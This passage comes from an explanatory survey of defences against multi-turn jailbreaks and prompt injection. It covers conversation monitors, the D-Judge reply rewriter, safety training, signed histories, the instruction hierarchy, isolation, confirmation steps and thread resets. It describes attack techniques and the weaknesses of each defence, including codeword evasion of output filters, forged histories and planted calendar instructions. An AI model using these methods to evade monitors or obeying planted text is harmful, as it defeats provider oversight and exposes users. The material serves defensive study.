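which means that at some point $p$ is true and $q$ is true on the next turn. For the film bot, $p$ could be "the user is trying to learn the ending" and $q$ could be "the bot reveals part of it". Other facts record whether an earlier goal is still active, so a pattern can take account of something the user did many turns ago.

Every pattern requires a substantive contribution from the assistant, so a user can't trigger an alert just by asking a suspicious question. In live use, SpecGuard withholds each reply until the check is complete. THRD checks a reply only after the user has received it and applies the result to the next turn, which could be too late if a single reply contains everything the attacker wanted.

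SpecGuard also identifies the rule and the turns behind each alarm, so a reviewer can check the decision. Li and colleagues report that it detected attacks better than several open guard models on multi-turn tests while limiting false alarms. But the logic is only as reliable as the facts it receives. If unusual wording hides the user's goal, the rule for that goal won't apply.

TurnGate is a trained model that chooses to pass or block at each turn. During training, it receives a reward for each choice, and in the original method the rewards from all later turns also affect how it learns from an earlier one. Wei and colleagues tested whether it needs to look so far ahead. If $g_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, a shorter version of the training signal is roughly

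$$G_t = g_t + g_{t+1} + \dots + g_{t+w},$$

where $w$ is the number of later turns that count. Once the researchers had recalibrated the threshold for blocking, the choice of $w$ hardly mattered. TurnGate's combined detection score had a standard deviation of only 0.16% across the versions, and the reward from the current turn alone worked nearly as well as all the later ones.

This makes TurnGate simpler to train, but the monitor may still need to read earlier messages. The researchers shortened the stretch of later rewards used in training, which is separate from how much of the conversation the monitor reads before deciding. The small spread also shows only that the versions performed alike, not how well they performed.

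Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers check the user's input and the model's output separately. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Their 2026 successor checks a reply together with the exchange that led to it, so it can catch replies whose meaning depends on earlier messages. For example, a user might ask the film bot to write "maple" wherever it would name the killer. A filter that checks only replies could miss the meaning of "Maple did it for his sister", which is obvious when read with the request.

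### Misleading the attacker's judge

Many automated attackers depend on a judge that scores each reply to track the attack's progress. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to make those scores unreliable. Their system rewrites every reply before it leaves the provider, keeping the meaning but changing how harmful the wording seems. A separate check rejects a rewrite unless it and the original imply each other.

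Suppose the film bot replies that the porter would do anything for his sister. D-Judge might change this to "his devotion to her knows no limits". The new sentence reveals nothing more about the plot, but it sounds darker, so the attacker's judge may give it a higher score. The attacker could then build on a reply that didn't help it get the ending, or stop because the judge wrongly scored the attack as a success.

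Gong and colleagues generated pairs of replies that meant the same thing but received different scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and trained the rewriter to prefer the version that seemed more harmful. In a test on GPT-4o, rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced X-Teaming's success. Rewriting every reply reduced the success of all five multi-turn attacks and both single-message attacks in the study. Performance on ordinary benchmarks dropped only slightly, and combining D-Judge with circuit breakers improved protection.

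D-Judge doesn't remove forbidden content, because its rewrites must preserve the meaning. If the bot names the killer, the rewritten reply names him too. The defence makes it harder for a program to get the bot to give that answer, so it should do much less against a person who reads the replies and can tell a dramatic sentence from a revealing one. Ordinary users also receive the rewritten text, so on a subject such as medication or self-defence they could get an answer that sounds more alarming than the one the model wrote. A benchmark that checks only for correct answers might not detect this.

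### Training on whole conversations

A developer can also train the model itself to handle these conversations. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes several ways to do this. The most direct is to collect multi-turn attacks, write safe replies to them and train the model to imitate those replies. Two collections published for this purpose are XGuard-Train, from X-Teaming, and SafeMTData, from ActorAttack.

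Other methods give the model pairs of replies and train it to prefer the safer one. RED QUEEN Guard uses conversations in which the user hides a harmful purpose. MUSE-D searches for successful attacks and also trains on the risky turns earlier in them, so the model can learn to respond more safely before the last request. MAGIC trains an attacker and a defender against each other, so the attacks can change as the defender improves.

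For all of these methods, the developer has to decide which reply should change. In the film example, the fourth reply reveals the murder, but the third has already disclosed that the porter crosses a line. Training the bot to refuse only the fourth question would leave most of the secret exposed. If the developer marks the whole conversation as bad, the bot may learn to avoid all questions about the porter, even who plays him. *Not All Turns Matter* concludes that existing methods improve overall resistance but still make both kinds of mistake. They can miss risk that builds up early, or respond so broadly that the model becomes less helpful.

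A fair comparison of a model before and after training should therefore include harmless conversations on the same subjects, as well as attacks that were not used to generate the training data. If X-Teaming succeeds less often against a model trained on XGuard-Train, the model may have learned to recognise that attack's patterns without becoming much safer against Crescendo.

Circuit breakers, whose developers trained them on single exchanges, had a similar limit: they stopped most single-message attacks but did much less against Crescendo.

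### CrescendoX against three added defences

Zhang and colleagues tested three defences against CrescendoX, their hybrid of Crescendo and X-Teaming. Backtranslation infers what request could have produced the model's reply and checks whether the model would refuse that request. Aligner uses a second model to edit replies to make them safer. Neural Barrier Function (NBF), the only one of the three built for several turns, tracks the conversation as a changing state and is meant to block moves into unsafe states.

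The table gives CrescendoX's success rates in per cent. The first column comes from the researchers' main comparison of models, which may have used slightly different settings.

| Target model | No added defence | Backtranslation | Aligner | NBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.7 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 86.2 | 80.4 | 81.1 |

The attack still succeeded at least 79% of the time in every case. The largest apparent reduction in the success rate was less than 10 points, and with Backtranslation on GPT-4o the rate was slightly higher than without it. For a rate near 80% on 159 requests, the margin of error is about 6 points, so most of these differences could be chance. NBF did no better than the other two defences, even though it processes the whole conversation.

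The tests don't show that THRD is the better defence, although its results look very different from these. They used different target models, and nobody ran CrescendoX against THRD or X-Teaming against NBF under the same conditions. The tests do show that access to the whole conversation isn't enough to stop a strong attack.

### A detector that reads gradients

Some detectors look inside the target model. GradSafe calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which training would push the model's weights to make a particular output more likely. It adds the word "Sure" after a user's message and compares the resulting gradient with the typical gradient for harmful requests:

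$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla L(x),\, g_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is the message, $\nabla L(x)$ is its gradient and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the typical gradient for a harmful message. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. GradSafe can therefore flag a request before the model starts its reply.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to conversations. The researchers scored groups of neighbouring user messages and gave each conversation the highest score among its groups. The attacks were 537 conversations by Scale AI's human red-teamers, and the main target model was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured detection by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

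With groups of three messages, the detector reached 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations that a language model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. Against 2,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection, it reached only 0.76. The threshold that had worked best on the artificial conversations flagged 8.7% of them and 90.9% of the real ones.

That second figure may overstate the problem somewhat, since some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or other hostile-looking text. The researchers kept them because real traffic includes such material. Even so, a monitor that flags nine conversations in ten is useless, and a developer who tested it only on the polished artificial chats would have expected it to work almost perfectly.

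More context made the detector worse. It separated attacks from real conversations best when it scored each user message alone (0.81) and worst when it scored seven messages or the whole history together (both about 0.74). The researchers think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. THRD improved with access to the history, but it uses a language model to interpret how the conversation has developed, whereas this detector combines all the text into one gradient and reads only the user's messages.

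That last limitation matters most for Crescendo, which gets the target to supply the sensitive material. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, scoring single messages did no better than chance (0.50). Scoring groups of three messages gave 0.31, meaning that the detector usually rated successful attacks as less harmful than ordinary conversations. Nobody had designed those attacks to evade the detector. Llama Guard 3 did even worse on them when it could read only the user's messages, although its developers built it to check replies too.

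The detector also failed on Qwen2.5 7B, where the best result was 0.59 and scoring the whole history worked better than scoring one message. A developer would therefore have to choose the amount of context and the threshold separately for each model, using real conversations.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can adapt to a defence in two ways. During a conversation, they can react to refusals and altered replies. Before the conversation, if they know how the defence works, they can design a new attack to get past it. Most of these tests allowed only the first kind of adaptation or none.

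| Defence | Attack in the test | Could the attacker react during the conversation? | Was the attack designed around the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| THRD | X-Teaming and Tempest | Yes | No |
| D-Judge | Five multi-turn attacks | Yes | Only in part: the researchers varied the attacker's judge |
| Backtranslation, Aligner and NBF | CrescendoX | Yes | No |
| TurnGate, in the reward test | Existing conversations | No | No |
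| SpecGuard | The same dialogues for every monitor | No | No |
| GradSafe for conversations | Existing conversations | No | No |

Reacting to refusals helps an attacker. When the THRD team removed the rule that makes THRD keep refusing after its first refusal, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. But X-Teaming had no information about THRD's scoring, and the team accepts that an attack designed around THRD's instructions, or one that spreads its purpose over many more turns, could succeed more often. The rule also applies only to the current thread, so if an attacker opens a new one or edits the message that caused the refusal, the monitor may have no record of the earlier attempt unless the provider keeps one elsewhere.

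An attacker who knows about D-Judge might replace the judge with a person, or with a model that ignores tone and checks only for specific facts. Anthropic's original classifiers faced a more demanding test because the company invited people to try to break them, and a person who knows a filter is there can change tactics in ways a fixed attack program cannot.

### False alarms in long conversations

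A monitor that checks every turn has a new chance to make a mistake each time. If it wrongly flags a harmless turn with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ turns is $1 - (1-f)^n$, by the same formula as for an attacker's retries. With an error rate of 1% per turn, this comes to $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, for a conversation of twenty turns. The table shows the share of harmless conversations that a monitor would flag at two error rates:

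| Length of conversation | 1% error per turn | 0.1% error per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 turns | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 turns | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 50 turns | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 turns | 63.4% | 9.5% |

To flag only 1% of harmless twenty-turn conversations, the monitor would need an error rate of about 0.05% per turn.

A monitor's false alarms are seldom independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses may set off several in one conversation, while someone who asks for recipes never does. If all the false alarms fell in the same few conversations, a 1% per-turn error rate could affect as few as 1% of twenty-turn conversations. Fewer conversations would be affected overall, but the same people would repeatedly lose access to answers they need for legitimate reasons.

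THRD's false refusals on XSTest don't show how often this would happen, because XSTest consists of single prompts. It doesn't test whether the risk score gradually rises over a long, harmless conversation about crime fiction, or how many users would be locked out by the rule that refuses everything after the first refusal. A better test would use complete conversations from real users and report the share with at least one false alarm.

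A detector's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. At its best setting for Llama, the gradient detector caught 50.8% of the human attacks and flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 conversations, 100 of which are attacks. At those rates, the detector would catch about 51 attacks and flag 9,990 harmless conversations, so only about one in 200 flagged conversations would be an attack. A provider could use the flags to choose which conversations a slower, more accurate monitor should check, but blocking every flagged conversation would mostly affect innocent users.

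## Defences that protect the thread itself

A monitor has to recognise an attack from what people write, but other defences control the thread directly. They limit what can enter it, how much authority each piece of text has, or how long the text stays in the model's input. For example, if the cinema chain keeps the film bot's replies on its own server, visitors can't rewrite them. But this doesn't stop the user who learns the ending through four innocent-looking questions, because she hasn't forged anything.

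### Keeping or signing the history

A service can prevent forged replies by storing the thread and accepting only the user's newest message. If developers keep the history, the provider can sign it cryptographically instead. Russinovich and Salem proposed both measures after their Context Compliance Attack.

A signature could work like this. The provider holds a secret key $k$. After each turn, it calculates a short code from the key and the whole history,

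$$\tau_t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(H_t),$$

and returns it with the reply. MAC stands for message authentication code, a standard tool in cryptography. Changing a single character of $H_t$ almost certainly changes the code, and nobody can calculate the new one without the key. The developer's software sends $H_t$ and $\tau_t$ back with the next message, and the provider rejects the request if they don't match. A user who turned the film bot's refusal into an offer would need a new code, which she couldn't produce.

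The code has to cover the whole history. If the provider signed each message separately, an attacker could leave out a refusal, or combine real replies from several threads into a conversation that never took place. Even a code that covers the whole thread doesn't stop an attacker from going back a turn. The code for $H_2$ is still valid after the conversation reaches $H_3$, so an attacker whose third question fails can return to $H_2$ and try a different one. To prevent this, the provider would have to record the newest version of each thread, and ordinary users could no longer edit a message and resubmit it.

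Developers also have good reasons to change a history, such as adding sample replies or cutting old messages to fit the context window. Either change would invalidate the signature. The provider could accept unsigned messages and label them as the developer's work, but then the defence would depend on how the model treats the label.

Anthropic's ban on prefilling newer Claude models still allows invented replies earlier in the thread, so it doesn't block the Context Compliance Attack or a many-shot history. A ban on all assistant messages from outside would block both, but it would also prevent legitimate uses of those messages.

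None of these measures controls what a user types. A user can paste an invented dialogue into a single message, and the server will correctly store it as the user's text. In the experiments on many-shot prompts and Crescendo, changing the labels or moving the history into one user message made little difference, so an attacker may not need real assistant messages.

Signing doesn't stop planted instructions either. If an agent reads a poisoned web page, the page becomes a genuine part of the history, and the provider will sign it with everything else. An attacker with a stolen login can also get around server storage, as Kupchik showed by adding a message to a Copilot thread. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) recommends guarding against stolen logins by watching for unusual activity from access tokens that someone may be reusing.

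### Ranking text by authority

In 2024, OpenAI described a training method called the instruction hierarchy, which teaches models to rank instructions by source. The model learns from examples to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and to ignore it if it conflicts with them. If a recipe page contains an instruction to advertise olive oil, the model should then ignore that instruction, because the user never asked for advertisements and the page has no authority to add them.

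This only works if the model can tell where each instruction came from. In the 2025 ChatInject experiments, imitation markers made planted instructions far more successful. In the 2026 tests in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, most models almost always ignored a fake user command on a web page, which suggests that they had learned to distrust such commands. But every model obeyed more than half the time once the page also contained forged reasoning.

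The application can also undermine the ranking by mislabelling text. OpenClaw labelled messages from everyone in a group chat as "user", and Amazon Bedrock put session summaries into the system instructions. Even a model that followed its ranking perfectly would have obeyed an instruction planted in one of those messages or summaries.

Ranking does much less against steering. Users have the authority to ask questions, and the film bot's second user never openly contradicts the system instructions. Ranking also has little effect on a forged reply, which usually works as a precedent and may contain no instruction. An attacker who calls a model through an API can often write the system instructions too, so the attacker's own instructions get top priority.

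### Marking and isolating outside text

An application can place outside text between two labels and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. If the labels are always the same, an attacker can learn them and add a false closing label to a web page. Using a random label for each request makes this much harder, because the attacker can't know it in advance. The application can also remove anything from the text that looks like a real role marker, which would block the simplest kind of imitation.

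The model still reads the marked text, though, and may follow an instruction in it. MITRE's suggested guidelines for models include treating outside content as untrusted, but MITRE says such guidelines work best alongside separate checks on inputs, outputs and tool use.

Isolation is stricter because it keeps the raw text away from the main model. Google and OpenAI had tried a form of it, but the components that read the raw text still passed free text, including the attacker's instruction, to the main model. Nassi and colleagues recommend that each agent share only its output with the orchestrator, but this alone would not have stopped their attack because the planted event title was part of the output.

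The protection improves as the output becomes more restricted. MITRE recommends using software outside the agent to check that data has the expected format. A recipe reader, for instance, might return only quantities and ingredients from a fixed list of foods. It could report "olive oil, 60 ml" but not a request to promote a particular brand. A calendar reader could pass on only the time and length of each event, and the application would show the event titles on the user's screen without giving them to the model.

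This makes the assistant less useful. A model that never receives meeting titles can't identify which meeting is about the budget, and an article summary has to be free text. Developers can isolate dates, prices and other simple values quite thoroughly, but many people use an assistant because it can read ordinary prose.

### Confirmation before an action

A planted instruction does less harm if the agent has to ask a person before it acts. MITRE recommends scaling human approval to the consequences of the task, from little or no checking for minor tasks to several approvers for the most serious ones. It also recommends limiting automatic tool use once untrusted data has entered the model's context.

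In a long thread, this second rule soon affects almost everything. A web page from the third turn is still in the input at the tenth, so the agent can't safely lift the restriction after one reply. The Gemini attacks took advantage of exactly this kind of delay, since the planted title told the assistant to wait until the user said thanks. Suppose each turn has an independent 20% chance of bringing in outside text. After ten turns, the share of threads under restriction would be

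$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

Users who have to approve nearly every action may start approving without reading.

Nassi and colleagues suggest a way to ask less often, which they call A/B testing. The application runs the request twice, once with the outside data and once without it, and asks the user to confirm if the outcomes differ. Let $H^-$ be the history with the outside text removed, and let $A$ be the action the model chooses. The application asks for confirmation when

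$$A(H, q_t) \neq A(H^-, q_t).$$

If the user says thanks, the model opens the windows if it has the poisoned calendar data and does nothing otherwise. The application compares the two results and warns the user. It has to make this comparison both when the model reads the calendar and at the later turn, because nothing suspicious happens at first.

Comparing actions makes more sense than comparing the wording of replies. An answer about tomorrow's meetings will always change if the model can't read the calendar, and a model can word the same answer differently on two runs. Even an action may differ for a good reason. If the user asks Gemini to reply to an email that contains the address to write to, the outside text should affect what the model does. Running every request twice also takes more compute.

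Confirmation can't prevent harm from the reply itself. When Kupchik's planted message made Copilot give London as the capital of France, there was no action to confirm. Confirmation also doesn't stop steering, because the person who wants the forbidden action will confirm it. Requiring someone else's approval could help in that case. For example, a manager might have to agree before an agent makes a payment.

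Nassi and colleagues also suggest that assistants show a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, report every action afterwards and let users reverse it. Reversal helps if the assistant has opened a window, but not if it has leaked an email to an attacker.

### Google's changes and the revised ratings

Google responded to the Gemini attacks with several of these measures. According to its statement in the paper by Nassi and colleagues, it extended user confirmation to risky operations involving email, calendar and document data, other applications or connected devices. It improved its detection of suspicious web addresses, which the assistant removes from its replies. It also deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions and strengthened its defences against instructions hidden in content the user provides.

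These changes help against different attacks. Confirmation should make it much harder to open someone's windows without their knowledge, and the checks on web addresses should help protect meeting details that an attacker tries to send out in a link. Spam and abusive replies involve no action, so the classifier is probably the main protection against them.

Google says it tested the changes internally by rerunning the researchers' prompts and scenarios, along with many variations, and that the tests confirmed the defences were robust. In its statement, Google doesn't give success rates from before or after the changes, or say whether the testers designed new attacks to get around the defences, which is a harder test than varying old ones.

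The researchers then lowered their own risk ratings from mostly high or critical to between very low and medium. The new ratings assume five measures that the researchers had proposed themselves: isolation between agents, fixed rules to check inputs and outputs, A/B testing, confirmation for operations that involve outside data, and limits on how many agents or tools a single request can start. The researchers didn't assess Google's changes, although their abstract says the new ratings respond to "deployed mitigations". Google's list overlaps with theirs, mainly on confirmation.

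The harm from each scenario stayed the same in the new ratings, and only the likelihood changed. The researchers judged that an attacker would now need expert knowledge of AI (1 point), a cluster of specialised processors (1), details of how the defences work (0) and several months of preparation (0). The attack would still be possible at any time (3) and still rely on something the user does often (2). The average is

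$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17,$$

down from 2.5 for most of the original attacks. Anything from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely", so the new score is only just inside that range. If the attacker could prepare in less than a month, that factor would get 1 point and the average would rise to 1.33, or "moderately likely". The last column of the table applies the researchers' own scoring rules to that case.

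| Scenarios | Original risk | Revised risk | Risk with under a month of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video, stealing emails, worm | Critical | Medium | High |
| Phishing, stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium | High |
| Abusive replies, boiler, lights, location | High | Low | Medium |
| Spam, calendar changes, downloading a file | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low | Very low |

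If preparation took less than a month instead of the estimated several months, six of the 14 scenarios would therefore return to high risk. The estimate is for the first attacker to get past the defences. If that person published the method, others could copy it with much less time and skill until Google blocked it.

These ratings, like the original ones, are expert judgements and not measured attack rates, so the fall from critical to medium doesn't show how much less often a poisoned invitation would work.

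### Clearing a thread

Starting a new thread removes a planted instruction unless the application can reload it from elsewhere, such as the calendar, stored memory or a configuration file.

If the planted text arrived at turn $s$, the application can restore $H_{s-1}$, the last version of the thread from before the attack. This is safer than deleting only the planted message, because it also removes any later replies the text influenced, which may repeat the instruction. However, the user loses all legitimate work from turn $s$ onwards.

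To do this, the application needs a record of where each piece of text came from and when it arrived. MITRE recommends keeping such records, along with known good versions to restore, under a mitigation called Memory Hardening. The mitigation covers stored chat history, conversation summaries and saved preferences. It also aims to stop saved data from becoming instructions with more authority, as the web page text did in Unit 42's attack on Bedrock.

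An application could also remove outside text automatically after a few turns. In the Gemini attacks, though, the planted title could take effect on the next message, so only a very short limit would prevent them. A short limit would also inconvenience anyone who wants to ask several questions about the same document.

Resets don't stop an attacker who forges the conversation history, because the attacker can send the false history again. A reset can also help an attacker who is steering the model, because it removes the model's earlier refusals. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, attackers who resumed a failed conversation did better with a shorter history than with all their earlier messages.

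### Separating people in a shared thread

A shared thread needs rules about whose instructions count for whom. The simplest solution is to give each person a private thread, but then the agent can't follow a group discussion, which may be why the team added it to the channel. If the thread stays shared, the application should at least record who sent each message and store that record where messages can't alter it.

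For agents that serve several people, MITRE recommends role-based permissions and access to only the tools and data that a task requires. It also matters whose permissions the agent uses. Suppose a trainee posts an instruction in the thread to send the price list to an outside address with every update. The trainee can't open the price list, so the agent doesn't send it. The next day, the sales manager asks the agent to update the list. If the agent uses the manager's permissions, it can now carry out the trainee's instruction too.

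A stricter rule would let the agent do only what everyone whose text is in the thread could do. If $P_u$ is the set of actions that person $u$ may take, and $U(H)$ is everyone who contributed to the history, the permitted actions are

$$P(H) = \bigcap_{u \in U(H)} P_u.$$

This is the overlap between all their permissions. In the example, the agent couldn't open the price list while the trainee's message was in the input, so the planted instruction would fail. But the manager's legitimate request would fail too, and a single message from a guest could leave the agent unable to do much. The application could avoid this by excluding the trainee's messages from the input when the manager asks for something sensitive.

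Permissions also don't control what the agent recommends. A colleague's instruction to favour one supplier would still affect the quotes other people receive, because nobody needs special access to get a recommendation.

### The entries in ATLAS and D3FEND

In May 2026, a copy of MITRE's Thread entry on the third-party site PromptRiskDB listed no mitigations. The July release of ATLAS links Thread to one, AI Red Team, which MITRE created on 21 July 2026. For this mitigation, MITRE advises organisations to put controlled malicious instructions into long-lived or shared threads, then check isolation, trust handling, resets, expiry and monitoring.

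Red-teaming shows whether a defence works but doesn't block an attack by itself. The entry implies that a product should have all five protections but doesn't specify how to build them. Memory Hardening covers stored chat history, so it would also fit here, but MITRE links it only to the Memory entry and to the parent technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning.

The neighbouring entries are therefore also useful to someone looking for defences. In the same release, the entry for prompt injection, which is how planted instructions get into a thread, has seven mitigations, including access controls, filters and logging, and the jailbreak entry has four. MITRE lists human approval and limits on tool use under the entry for misuse of an agent's tools, but both could also reduce the harm from a poisoned thread.

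MITRE's D3FEND connects attacks with defences through the digital objects that both affect, such as files or network traffic. Its page for Thread listed no such objects in August 2026, and neither did its page for the parent technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, in September, so D3FEND linked neither technique to any defence. This is a gap in the catalogue and isn't evidence that the attack has no defences.

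A team could follow the ATLAS advice by putting a harmless instruction on a web page, such as a request to end every reply with a certain word, and having an agent read the page in a test thread. The team would then count how often the agent obeys over the next 50 turns, and check whether the word appears in other people's threads and whether it disappears after a reset. Repeating the test with one defence turned off at a time would show how much each contributes. MITRE also advises that human testers adapt to the defences they encounter, and that the team remove any lasting instructions afterwards.

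### Which measures stop which attacks

The table shows the expected effect of each measure, based on how it works and on the tests above. "Forging" here means sending a false history, while imitation markers on a web page count as "planting".

| Measure | Steering | Forging | Planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the history on a server | No effect, unless the server also prevents users from going back a turn | Stops false assistant messages, but not a dialogue pasted into a user message | No effect on text the agent reads or on stolen logins |
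| Signing the history | No effect on new messages or on going back a turn | Same as server storage | No effect |
| Banning prefilled replies | No effect | Stops a false start to the next reply, but not earlier false replies | No effect |
| Ranking text by authority | Little effect unless a request openly conflicts with the system instructions | Little effect | Reduces success, but imitation and wrong labels can defeat it |
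| Marking outside text | No effect | No effect | Makes imitation harder, but the model may still obey |
| Isolating outside text | No effect | No effect | Strong if only fixed types of data get through, weak if free text does |
| Confirmation before actions | Helps only if someone other than the attacker must approve | Same as for steering | Can stop harmful actions, but not misleading replies |
| Clearing or restoring a thread | No effect, and may help the attacker by removing refusals | No effect | Works if the instruction isn't also stored elsewhere |
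| Separating users | No effect | No effect | Protects users from each other, but not from a poisoned web page |
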